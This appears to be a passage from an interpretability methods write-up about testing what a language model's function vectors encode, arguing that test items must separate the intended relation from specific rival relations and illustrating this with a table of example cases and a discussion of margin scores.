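Like the neighbouring month, kilograms and the upside-down scale are specific rivals that could produce the same result, and a random control doesn't rule them out. A test of what a vector encodes has to specify such a rival and include items for which the rival and the intended relation give different answers. AmbiguousICL does this with translation as the rival. The table gives some made-up cases for other relations.

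| Intended relation | Rival | Item that can't separate them | Item that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Add "s" | cat → cats | child → children or "childs" |
| Past tense | Add "ed" | walk → walked | go → went or "goed" |
| Capital city | Largest city | France → Paris | Turkey → Ankara or Istanbul |
| English to French | Repeat the word | table → table | house → maison or house |

If a test set contains mostly items like those in the third column, a vector that encodes the rival relation will score well on it. The margin should therefore use only items like those in the fourth column.

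A margin near zero can mean that the vector produces the correct and rival answers equally often or that it produces neither, so the two shares should be reported separately. In the month experiment, a model that only repeated the query month would score 0, and one that named months at random would score −0.08, because two of the twelve months count as rivals and only one as correct. The test also needs at least one vector that succeeds under the same conditions. The full-year function vectors did so for the months, but no vector from Hendel's method did, so that method's negative margins are weak evidence about the effect of variety.

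Researchers may not think of the right rival relation in advance. In the month example, the researchers found theirs by reading the outputs. That is a sensible way to start, but a relation chosen to fit a set of outputs will do well on them. The fair test is whether it also predicts the outputs for new items, preferably with vectors from new prompts.
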